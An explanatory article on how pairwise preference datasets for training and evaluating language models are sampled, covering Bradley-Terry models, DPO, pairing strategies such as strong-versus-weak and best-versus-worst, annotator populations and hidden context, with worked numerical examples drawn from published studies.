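# Sampling design of pairwise preference data for training and evaluating AI models

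## The parts of a pairwise preference dataset

A pairwise preference dataset is a collection of judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of AI language models use these datasets to train models to produce more of what people preferred, and to evaluate models by ranking them on how often people choose one model's responses over another's. Comparisons are popular because people often find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give a single answer a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

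Preference training is one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes two other parts: fine-tuning on instructions and good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style, along with subtle qualities that are hard to write tests for.

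Building a pairwise preference dataset requires choosing the prompts, the responses, the pairs of responses to compare, and the people who judge them. The sampling design is the set of rules for making these choices, including how often each item appears. Two teams can ask the same people and still get different rankings because they sampled differently.

### One record, from prompt to label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. The team sampled these prompts by programming language, and 38% were for Python. If a coding prompt came late in a conversation, the team replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from its own pool of models, and annotators saw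 only the replacements. General and scientific prompts came from WildChat-1M, a larger and more recent collection, which the team sampled by topic and complexity.

Two different models then answered the question. They came from a pool of 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and had licences allowing commercial use. The models ranged in size from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to a Nemotron model with 340 billion.

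Three to five annotators then judged each pair of responses independently. Those judging coding questions needed work experience in software engineering. Each annotator either graded the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale, or rejected both responses as invalid. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the internet but could not consult a language model.

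The team combined the grades for each record into one label by averaging the three that agreed best and rounding the result. For example, if four annotators gave +2, +2, +1 and −2, the team dropped the −2, averaged the rest to 1.67 and rounded to 2, which means the second response is better. The label doesn't show that one annotator disagreed. The team discarded a record if any annotator rejected both responses or if the three closest grades spread over more than two points. Records that averaged out to zero stayed in the public release, but the team left them out when it trained models on the data.

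Other collectors do nearly all of this differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 comparisons, each made by a person who typed a prompt, read replies from two models and voted. A tie counts as half a win. A vote that both replies are bad counts as zero, the same as a loss, whereas NVIDIA's team deleted such records.

### The four parts

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, boil a record down to a prompt x, two responses y₀ and y₁, and a label ℓ that marks which of the two won. They define the sampling distribution of such records by four parts:

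1. the query distribution p(x), from which the prompts come;
2. the distribution p(y₀ | x) of the first response;
3. the distribution p(y₁ | x) of the second response, which may be the same as that of the first and in open datasets often is;
4. the preference classifier p(ℓ | x, y₀, y₁), the chance that the judgment goes one way or the other, given the prompt and both responses.

The collector specifies the prompts and the two response distributions, but the environment in which the judging happens determines the preference classifier. For example, NVIDIA's team could choose the 17 models, but it could not set the share of engineers, 70%, who would prefer the longer of two scripts.

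That division needs a small qualification, because the collector does choose the environment. NVIDIA's team wrote guidelines telling annotators to check code for sufficient comments and to penalise answers in the wrong language. It also hired two vendors, whose labels differ. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged the general, scientific and coding prompts, mostly gave grades near −2 or +2, while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual prompts, mostly gave grades near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its annotators to take firmer positions, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because Translated's annotators judged all of the multilingual prompts and none of the others. The effects of prompts and judges are even harder to separate in an arena, where people judge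 their own questions, so a change in the prompts also means a change in the judges.

Responses can be paired under different rules. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes the simplest one, in which both responses are drawn independently from a single response sampling distribution, μ, so that response i comes first and response j second with probability μᵢμⱼ. HelpSteer3 breaks this independence by requiring the two responses to come from different models. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) goes further and lets the collector generate a large pool of responses for each prompt, then set the frequency of every pair directly, because human labels cost more than additional responses.

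### How often a pair meets, and who wins

Each of these pairing rules produces a comparison distribution, which is how often annotators judge each unordered pair of responses to a prompt, whatever the outcome. The preference probability P(i ≻ j) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response i to response j in a single judgment. A collector can double the comparisons between i and j without changing P(i ≻ j).

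Published datasets usually store the two quantities mixed together. The standard record is a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻) of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. How often a given triplet appears depends both on how often the pair met and on how often y⁺ won. Pukdee and colleagues start from the joint distribution P of these triplets and separate them again. Adding the two possible orders gives the frequency of the pair:

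P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)

Rescaled so that it sums to one over all pairs, this is the comparison distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the preference probability, as the share of the pair's meetings that y won:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records for one prompt, and 100 of them compare responses y and y′. Annotators preferred y in 60 of those and y′ in 40, so the formula gives a preference probability of 60/100 = 0.60. If 500 of the 1,000 records had compared this pair instead, with y winning 300 and y′ winning 200, the share of all records in which y beats y′ would rise from 6% to 30%, but the preference probability would still be 0.60. The share of all records depends on how often the collector chose to compare the pair, so measuring annotators' preference requires dividing y's wins over y′ by the number of times the two were compared.

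The formula gives zero divided by zero for a pair that nobody compared. It also recovers the preference of whatever produced the label, which in HelpSteer3 is a trimmed panel rather than one annotator. Panels exaggerate the preferences of their members. If three annotators vote independently, each with a 60% chance of preferring y, the majority prefers y 64.8% of the time.

Real datasets almost never repeat a pair, which is the bigger practical problem. HelpSteer3 has one final label per pair of responses, and prompts in Arena 140K hardly ever recur. A ratio of counts is useless when the counts are one and zero. Learning about responses outside the dataset, or even smoothing the noise within it, requires assuming some structure that connects the comparisons.

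### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual structure is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i ≻ j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Bradley-Terry is a stronger assumption than that preferences follow an order. Zhang and Ranganath give the example of a response that beats a second with probability 0.6, where the second beats a third with probability 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, the first must then beat the third with probability of about 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), but real annotators' preferences need not follow this rule.

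Because the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores, the comparisons determine the scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a good poem should score higher than a good proof. This does not matter for the training methods below. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for these methods, two sets of scores that differ only by such constants lead to the same optimal model.

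A reward model is a neural network that predicts the score. Developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that returns one number for a prompt and response together. They then train it to make the observed choices likely, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) averaged over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. It treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation, in which the score represents whatever influenced annotators' choices among the responses they were shown. A reward model can also score responses unlike any of those, but the data do little to determine what those scores should be.

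In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process would wander into regions where the reward model is unreliable, or settle on one high-scoring answer. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The quantity to maximise is

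E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the response probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best attainable model has a simple form: it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7; with β = 0.1, by a factor of about 22,000. The inverse, η = 1/β, is the update strength. (Notation varies: Chen and colleagues write β for what is here η.)

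Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the best model around, so that the score becomes β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the undetermined constant again, and it cancels in any comparison of two responses to one prompt. What remains can go straight into the reward model's loss, and the language model can learn from the triplets as if it were its own reward model:

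−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

In standard DPO, the reference model generates the responses in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer reusing public datasets, whose responses often come from other models. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, they propose first fitting a reference model to the preferred responses, which reduces but does not eliminate the mismatch between the two models.

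The standard evaluation metric is win rate, the average probability that a model's responses are preferred to those of a stated opponent on a stated set of prompts. The opponent, called the anchor, can be a single model or a mixture of models. A 70% win rate means very little without a stated anchor, because the same model might score 45% against a better one. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone.

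### Consistency, and two kinds of error

Each of these procedures produces an estimate, and an estimate can be wrong for two unrelated reasons.

One source of error is having too few labels. If annotators truly prefer y to y′ 60% of the time, the share observed in 100 independent judgments has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 judgments, it falls to about half a point. Collecting more labels reduces this kind of error, and the number needed is predictable.

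The other is that the procedure estimates the wrong quantity. Suppose a model beats a weak opponent 90% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time, so its win rate against an even mix of the two is 70%. If the comparison log has four matches against the weak opponent for every one against the strong, the raw share of wins converges to 82%. Collecting a million more comparisons in the same proportions would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 70%.

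A method is consistent for a target if its answer approaches that target as the data grow without limit. Consistency is defined only relative to a specific target. In the example, the raw share of wins is consistent for the win rate against a four-to-one mix of the two opponents, but not for the intended target, the win rate against an even mix. This is easy to fix by computing the win rate against each opponent separately and averaging the two equally, but only because both opponents appear in the log.

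Training methods can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible responses, so it generally cannot represent the true scores. DPO then finds the nearest scores the model can represent, weighting each pair by the number of times it was compared. Different counts give different trained models, and in bad cases the trained model reverses a preference or earns a lower average reward than the starting model.

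A related difficulty arises when annotators do not follow Bradley-Terry. Pukdee and colleagues find that the fit of a reward model again depends on the comparison distribution. The difficulty also affects DPO, where *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the question less studied. Chen and colleagues separate the two errors most cleanly. They assume every preference probability is known exactly, as though the collector had infinitely many labels, and show that the choice of μ still changes the trained model. Under Bradley-Terry preferences that dependence can vanish for some training objectives, but they call this invariance fragile.

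### Three responses

The smallest example of the problem has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. Each cell gives the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The diagonal is 0.50 by convention, and cells that mirror each other across it sum to one, so three numbers determine the whole matrix. A beats both B and C head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory. But it beats each of them only 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time.

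These numbers could easily arise if B and C were nearly the same essay, except that C contained an obvious mistake, and A were a terse list. Annotators who compare B with C notice the mistake, and almost all choose B. When they compare A with either essay, they decide on format, with 60% choosing the list and 40% choosing the essay, whether or not the essay contains the mistake.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this matrix. The odds of A beating B are 1.5 and the odds of B beating C are 19, so the odds of A beating C would have to be 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, which is a probability of about 0.97, but the annotators' probability is 0.60.

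## Sampling the responses to be compared

Three responses allow three comparisons: A with B, A with C, and B with C. How often each appears in a dataset depends on how the collector produces pairs. The table gives each comparison's share under six methods, excluding draws that produce the same response twice.

| How the pair arises | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from a model that writes A, B and C equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% |
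| Two draws from a model that writes A 10% of the time, B and C 45% each | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| One draw from a model that writes only A, one from a model that writes B and C equally often | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All pairs from a ranking of A, B and C | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Highest and lowest by an automatic score that puts B first and C last | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Essay B and a copy with a mistake added | 0% | 0% | 100% |

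The last two methods leave A out altogether, so no quantity of labels could reveal that most annotators prefer it to B.

### Where the two responses come from

The simplest method is to draw both responses from one model. If the model writes response i with probability μᵢ, the share of comparisons between two different responses i and j is

2μᵢμⱼ / (1 − Σₖ μₖ²)

where the denominator removes the draws that gave the same response twice. A response that the model seldom writes will seldom appear, however good it is. Developers can adjust μ through the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word. At temperature zero the model gives the same answer every time, so two draws make no pair at all.

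Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH, 2022) pairs responses from language models of a single family. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured the similarity of the two responses in each pair as the cosine between their vector representations. HH had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, a later dataset in which language models both wrote and ranked the responses.

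Sampling responses from several models gives more varied pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, gave 271,000 prompts to several strong models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They then had GPT-4o score the responses, which cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one.

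Because every pair includes the top-scoring response, two middling responses are never compared. GPT-4o both picks the pair and labels it, so the top-scoring response always wins. A preference probability calculated from these records would be 0 or 1 even if human annotators were evenly divided. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 also used a pool of models, but had people label the pairs.

Some collectors use responses written by people instead of models. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes pairs of responses from Reddit, and Shen and colleagues presume that people wrote them. A collector who does this can choose the forums but has little control over μ, which depends on who chose to reply and what they had already read. If votes supply the labels, earlier replies also have more time to collect votes, so the labels partly reflect when the replies were posted.

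A collector can also start from one response and change it, as in the last row of the table. Geng and colleagues suggest corrupting existing text, or asking people to make light edits to a weak model's output. Editing gives tight control over what differs between the two responses, but it covers few kinds of difference. A collector could learn a lot about mistakes from thousands of pairs like B and C, but not whether people want an essay or a list.

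### Turning one ranking into many pairs

According to Shen and colleagues, people ranked model-written responses for HH and, before it, for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and eight give 28. Researchers still study training on whole groups. For example, *GroupDPO* (2026) includes an all-pairs version of DPO, tested on groups of eight responses.

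The extra pairs from a ranking aren't independent observations. Someone who ranks four responses has put the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the fourth, and the other three pairs follow from these. Four responses have only 24 possible rankings, whereas six independent judgments could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. And if the annotator misread the prompt, the misreading affects all six pairs.

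Suppose 100 annotators each rank A, B and C. As before, 60 of them like lists and put A first, while 40 like essays and put A last. Their rankings produce 300 pairs, 200 of which involve A. But everyone who chose A over B also chose A over C, so the 200 pairs contain only 100 separate opinions about format. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points on A's 60% share of wins, when the correct figure is 4.9.

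Longer rankings also get more weight. A prompt with eight ranked responses contributes nearly five times as many pairs as a prompt with four, which is probably unintended. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs in its ranking fixes this. Developers also need to keep all the pairs from one ranking together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise some test responses will also appear in the training data, and the reward model's measured accuracy will probably be too high.

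### Pairs that are too alike

When two responses are almost equally good, annotators' labels are noisy. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) models this with a chance of a correct label that rises with Δ, the difference between the responses' true scores. In the paper's main setting, this chance is σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model. With Δ = 0.1, only 52.5% of labels are correct, and it would take about 1,600 judgments of that pair for the better response's lead to reach twice its standard error.

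Sun's team tested the effect of similarity with six language models and the HH prompts. They used a strong "golden" reward model in place of human annotators and added errors according to the formula. For each prompt, they generated ten responses. They built one dataset from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and the worst, then trained small reward models on each and used them to pick good responses to new prompts. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to raise the golden score of the responses they picked.

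Two responses drawn at random were, on average, about as close in score as the middle-ranked pairs. This finding is more worrying for data collectors because, if it holds elsewhere, the most common way of making a pair produces mostly hard comparisons. Comparing responses to different prompts helped a lot in these cases. That works well with a golden reward model, which puts every response on one scale, but people may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a proof. The harm from close pairs is also partly built into the experiment, since the researchers programmed the errors to increase as the scores got closer.

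Shen's team found a weaker effect using the labels that came with real datasets. They trained reward models on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

Sun's team selected for a gap in quality, while Shen's team selected for a difference in text, and two very different answers can be equally good. Shen's team also trained whole language models, whereas Sun's team trained small networks that read fixed numerical summaries of the text. The whole language models may learn more from a subtle difference.

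Random labelling errors do less damage than one might expect. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, a preference probability p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε = 0.3, a 60% preference for A over B shrinks to 54%, but A stays ahead. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B kept 93% of its peak accuracy on UltraFeedback and 79% on HH. Flipping labels mostly made reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 0.5.

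### The best and worst of many samples

One way to avoid pairs of similar quality is to generate many responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The comparison distribution then depends on the reward model as well as μ, so changing the reward model changes both which pairs appear and which response wins.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that, with this method, going from 5 responses per prompt to 200 did not consistently improve the trained models and made some worse.

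To find out why, they varied the pairs while keeping the prompts fixed. They used UltraFeedback prompts and four models: Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a lightly fine-tuned base version and an instruction-tuned version. Each model wrote 200 responses per prompt at temperature 0.8. For every prompt, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the reward scores, then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it.

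Seven responses make 21 types of pair. The researchers trained four models on each type with DPO, for a total of 84, and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic evaluation with 805 questions. They used a win rate adjusted to remove the advantage of long answers. The table gives the results, in per cent, for pairs in which the preferred response was the highest-scoring one.

| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
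|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| 2 standard deviations below mean | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| 1 below | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| Mean | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| 1 above | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| 2 above | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |

All four models performed worst when the rejected response was nearly as good as the preferred one. Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one also reduced performance, by amounts ranging from less than one point for Mistral instruct to five points for Llama instruct.

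Xiao's team recommends using a response two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one. The evidence for that exact point is mixed. With Llama instruct, rejected responses anywhere from that point up to the mean gave about 48%, but with Mistral instruct the score fell by more than five points over the same range. Each result comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

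It isn't clear why the lowest-ranked response makes a poor opponent. The researchers suspected overfitting, because pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss. A response that ranks last out of 200 may also have a glaring flaw, such as breaking off halfway, and learning to avoid it might teach a model little about its ordinary responses.

Their fix is to use the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of all the responses as the preferred one. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the lowest of 200. With 400 responses per prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 49.1% with this method, compared with 42.0% with pairing the highest and lowest. But an earlier team reported 48.2% for the same model by pairing the highest and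 lowest of five, so generating 80 times as many responses added about one point.

### A strong model against a weak one

A cheaper method, which needs no scoring, is to have a strong model and a weak model each answer the prompt and count the strong model's answer as preferred. Geng and colleagues used such pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model on which the Tülu 3 developers had begun their own preference training. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. The model's average across 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger generators and GPT-4o's scores.

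The larger model's answer isn't always better. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, which was no improvement over labelling by model size.

The researchers then varied the gap between the two models by pairing different sizes of Qwen 2.5. It comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairings. All seven models answered the same Tülu 3 prompts, and GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses from each on a scale from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average difference in grade between the paired models rose to about 0.55, and then levelled off.

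Two pairings left the trained model worse than before training. In one, responses from a 72B model were preferred over those from a 32B model, and in the other, over those from a 14B model. All of these generators were much stronger than the model being trained, and DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Geng's team suspects that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

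In reasoning tasks, a larger gap sometimes continues to help. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took all their rejected responses from one weak model, s1-3B, and their preferred responses from progressively stronger models, up to 49 billion parameters. All the training prompts were mathematics problems. As the gap grew, the model in training, Nemotron 8B, improved steadily on science and programming but hardly at all on mathematics. Lee's team thinks the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much. If so, the point at which results level off depends partly on how much room the model has to improve on the benchmarks.

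Lee's team also tested how much correctness matters. They drew both responses from the same model, Nemotron 4B, and used the same 3,500 problems to build four datasets: correct preferred to incorrect, correct to correct, incorrect to incorrect, and incorrect to correct. Nemotron 8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it, depending on the dataset. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse produced a small gain, so most of what the model learned from these pairs was something other than which answers were right.

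Developers have used strong-against-weak pairs in at least one major release. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a dataset of 200,000 prompts with preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. Both models reasoned at length before answering. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on such pairs raised its average across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9. Training it to imitate only the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5.

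The Olmo team used just two generators because few open models with visible reasoning were available for a pool. For their non-reasoning model, they combined strong-against-weak pairs with pairs judged by a language model, and they report that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

### Predicting the label from the wrong feature

In strong-against-weak data, the label depends only on which model wrote the response. Any feature that distinguishes the two models' responses will therefore predict the label, including length, bullet points and favourite phrases. Quality predicts it too, but may be harder to detect. These errors are worse than random ones because they all favour the strong model, and they carry over to any reward model fitted to the data.

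DPO can amplify even a trivial difference between preferred and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs in which the preferred response had three bold headings and the rejected response had two. The average number of headings in the model's responses rose from 5.9 to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training with the labels swapped lowered the average to 1.1, and training with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far past the three headings in the preferred responses.

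Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a feature like this gives away. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points with probability p_s and the weak model with probability p_w, independently of each other. If only one response has bullet points, guess the label from that. If both have them or neither does, toss a coin. Guessing in the better direction is right with probability

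1/2 + |p_s − p_w| / 2

If the strong model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the weak model 30%, guessing that the response with bullet points came from the strong model, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time without any information about quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Averages across the dataset can hide the problem. If the strong model uses more bullet points than the weak model for mathematics and fewer for chat, the two gaps may cancel out, but a language model can distinguish mathematics from chat and exploit both gaps.

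With a larger pool of generators, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the label less well. A feature stops predicting the label entirely only if it is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models are in the pool.

Curci's team measured these gaps in real pairs, starting with an existing preference dataset for Olmo 2 1B that had responses from many models and labels from a language-model judge. The preferred response there was the longer one 55% of the time. The team then generated new responses to the same prompts with fixed pairs of models, at a temperature of 0.2. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma 2 27B's was longer than Gemma 2 9B's in 87%.

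Length barely distinguished preferred from rejected responses for Olmo 2 7B against 1B, at 48%, but formatting can distinguish them even when length doesn't. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems. They measured how often it ranked a random preferred response above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance. The classifier scored 83% on a pair of Olmo 2 models whose responses differed little in length, and 100% on another pair of models.

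Training on the original dataset raised Olmo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. The models trained on fixed pairs were nevertheless better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, by a margin of about 27%. They probably learned a shortcut, since they got better at predicting the labels without improving at the tasks. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain.

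The original dataset also had a judge, which could explain its advantage. To test variety on its own, Curci's team drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to decide the labels. Three of the four models they trained did better than with fixed pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0% instead of 0.8%. But the results were still well below those from the judged data, so variety accounts for only part of the difference.

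These findings are hard to reconcile with Geng's, especially for Olmo 2. Geng's team raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 50.0 to 55.0 with one fixed pair, close to the 54.8 it reached on pooled and judged data. Curci's team found no improvement from fixed pairs with the 1-billion-parameter version. The two experiments differed in the size of the trained model, the generators and the benchmarks.

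One possible explanation is that Geng's generators were weaker than the model in training or close to it in ability, while some of Curci's pairs combined two much stronger models, as Geng's failed 72B pairings did. But this can't be the full explanation, because pairs with the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model also did poorly. Curci's team tried Olmo 3's successful pair, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, but they switched the reasoning off and trained smaller or older models. Training models of several sizes on the same pairs would help show why the results differ.

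A dataset can separate quality from length only if it contains enough counterexamples, which are pairs where the shorter response won. Statisticians call this condition overlap. If a classifier can predict every label from formatting alone, there are no counterexamples to upweight, and the collector has to generate new pairs. Drawing both responses from the same model prevents a classifier from using authorship to predict the label, but length will still be a good predictor if the judge prefers long answers.

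## Sampling the annotators

Whether judges prefer long answers depends on who they are. A preference probability is an average over the people doing the judging, so it describes a population of annotators as much as a pair of responses. If group g makes up a share w_g of the annotators, and its members prefer i to j with probability P_g(i ≻ j), then

P(i ≻ j) = Σ_g w_g P_g(i ≻ j)

Suppose group 1 prefers A to B 90% of the time and group 2 only 20%. With equal numbers from each group, A wins 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 55% of comparisons. With 30% from group 1 and 70% from group 2, A wins 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 41%, so the majority favours B even though neither group's preferences have changed. The majority favours B whenever group 1's share is below three-sevenths, or about 43%. These two groups would produce the running example's 60% if group 1 made up 57% of the annotators.

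A collector who recruits equal numbers from each group but wants to serve the 30:70 population can reweight the labels, provided they recorded each annotator's group. With 500 labels from each group, each label from group 1 counts as 0.6 of a vote and each label from group 2 as 1.4 votes. If 450 labels from group 1 and 100 from group 2 favor A, then A gets 450 × 0.6 + 100 × 1.4 = 410 of 1,000 votes, which matches the 41% for the 30:70 population.

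Reweighting gives an imprecise estimate when one group has few labels. With 980 labels from group 1 and 20 from group 2, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, about the same as 60 labels from a random sample of the target population would give. Reweighting doesn't work at all if the groups judged different pairs. If group 2 only compared B with C, no set of weights can recover its members' opinion of A. HelpSteer3 has this problem with its two vendors, whose annotators judged separate sets of prompts. Reweighting also requires that the members of a group who signed up think like those who didn't, which is especially doubtful when voters select themselves, as on public leaderboards.

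### Hidden context

Collectors often don't record the information needed for reweighting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and which instructions the annotator was following.

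Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developer asks customers whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the chatbot for the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

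Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant leaves 80% of customers 1 point worse off and the other 20%, the low-income students, 20 points better off. The average customer gains 3.2 points, but the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average customer would lose 0.4 points, but the comparison results would be the same. Siththaranjan's team proves that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit. A standard reward model ranks responses by average-win score, a response's average chance of beating the others. This ranking also gives annotators a reason to lie, because voting against a strong rival can help their favourite response.

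It isn't obvious that average benefit should decide, because a few people with extreme preferences could then override everyone else. Siththaranjan's team says this could be quite dangerous. But a developer can't weigh the stakes, in either direction, using labels that don't record them.

The team's remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model give each response a range of scores instead of one number. In the simplest version, response a gets a mean mₐ and a standard deviation sₐ, and the probability that it beats response b is

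Φ((mₐ − m_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the observed labels most likely. A second version, called categorical, gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed grid.

They tested this on HH, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets of labels doesn't receive the annotator's aim as input. The researchers took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully and, for each prompt, paired a safe response with a harmful one. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. The distributional results below are for the categorical version.

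| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers harmful response | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ordinary scoring | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores helped only when combined with cautious scoring, which ranks each response by the bottom 1% of its range and so penalises responses that people disagree about. That's a good rule when the disagreement is about harm. In the Pell Grant example, it could wrongly penalise the response that mentions the grant, because that is the one people disagree about.

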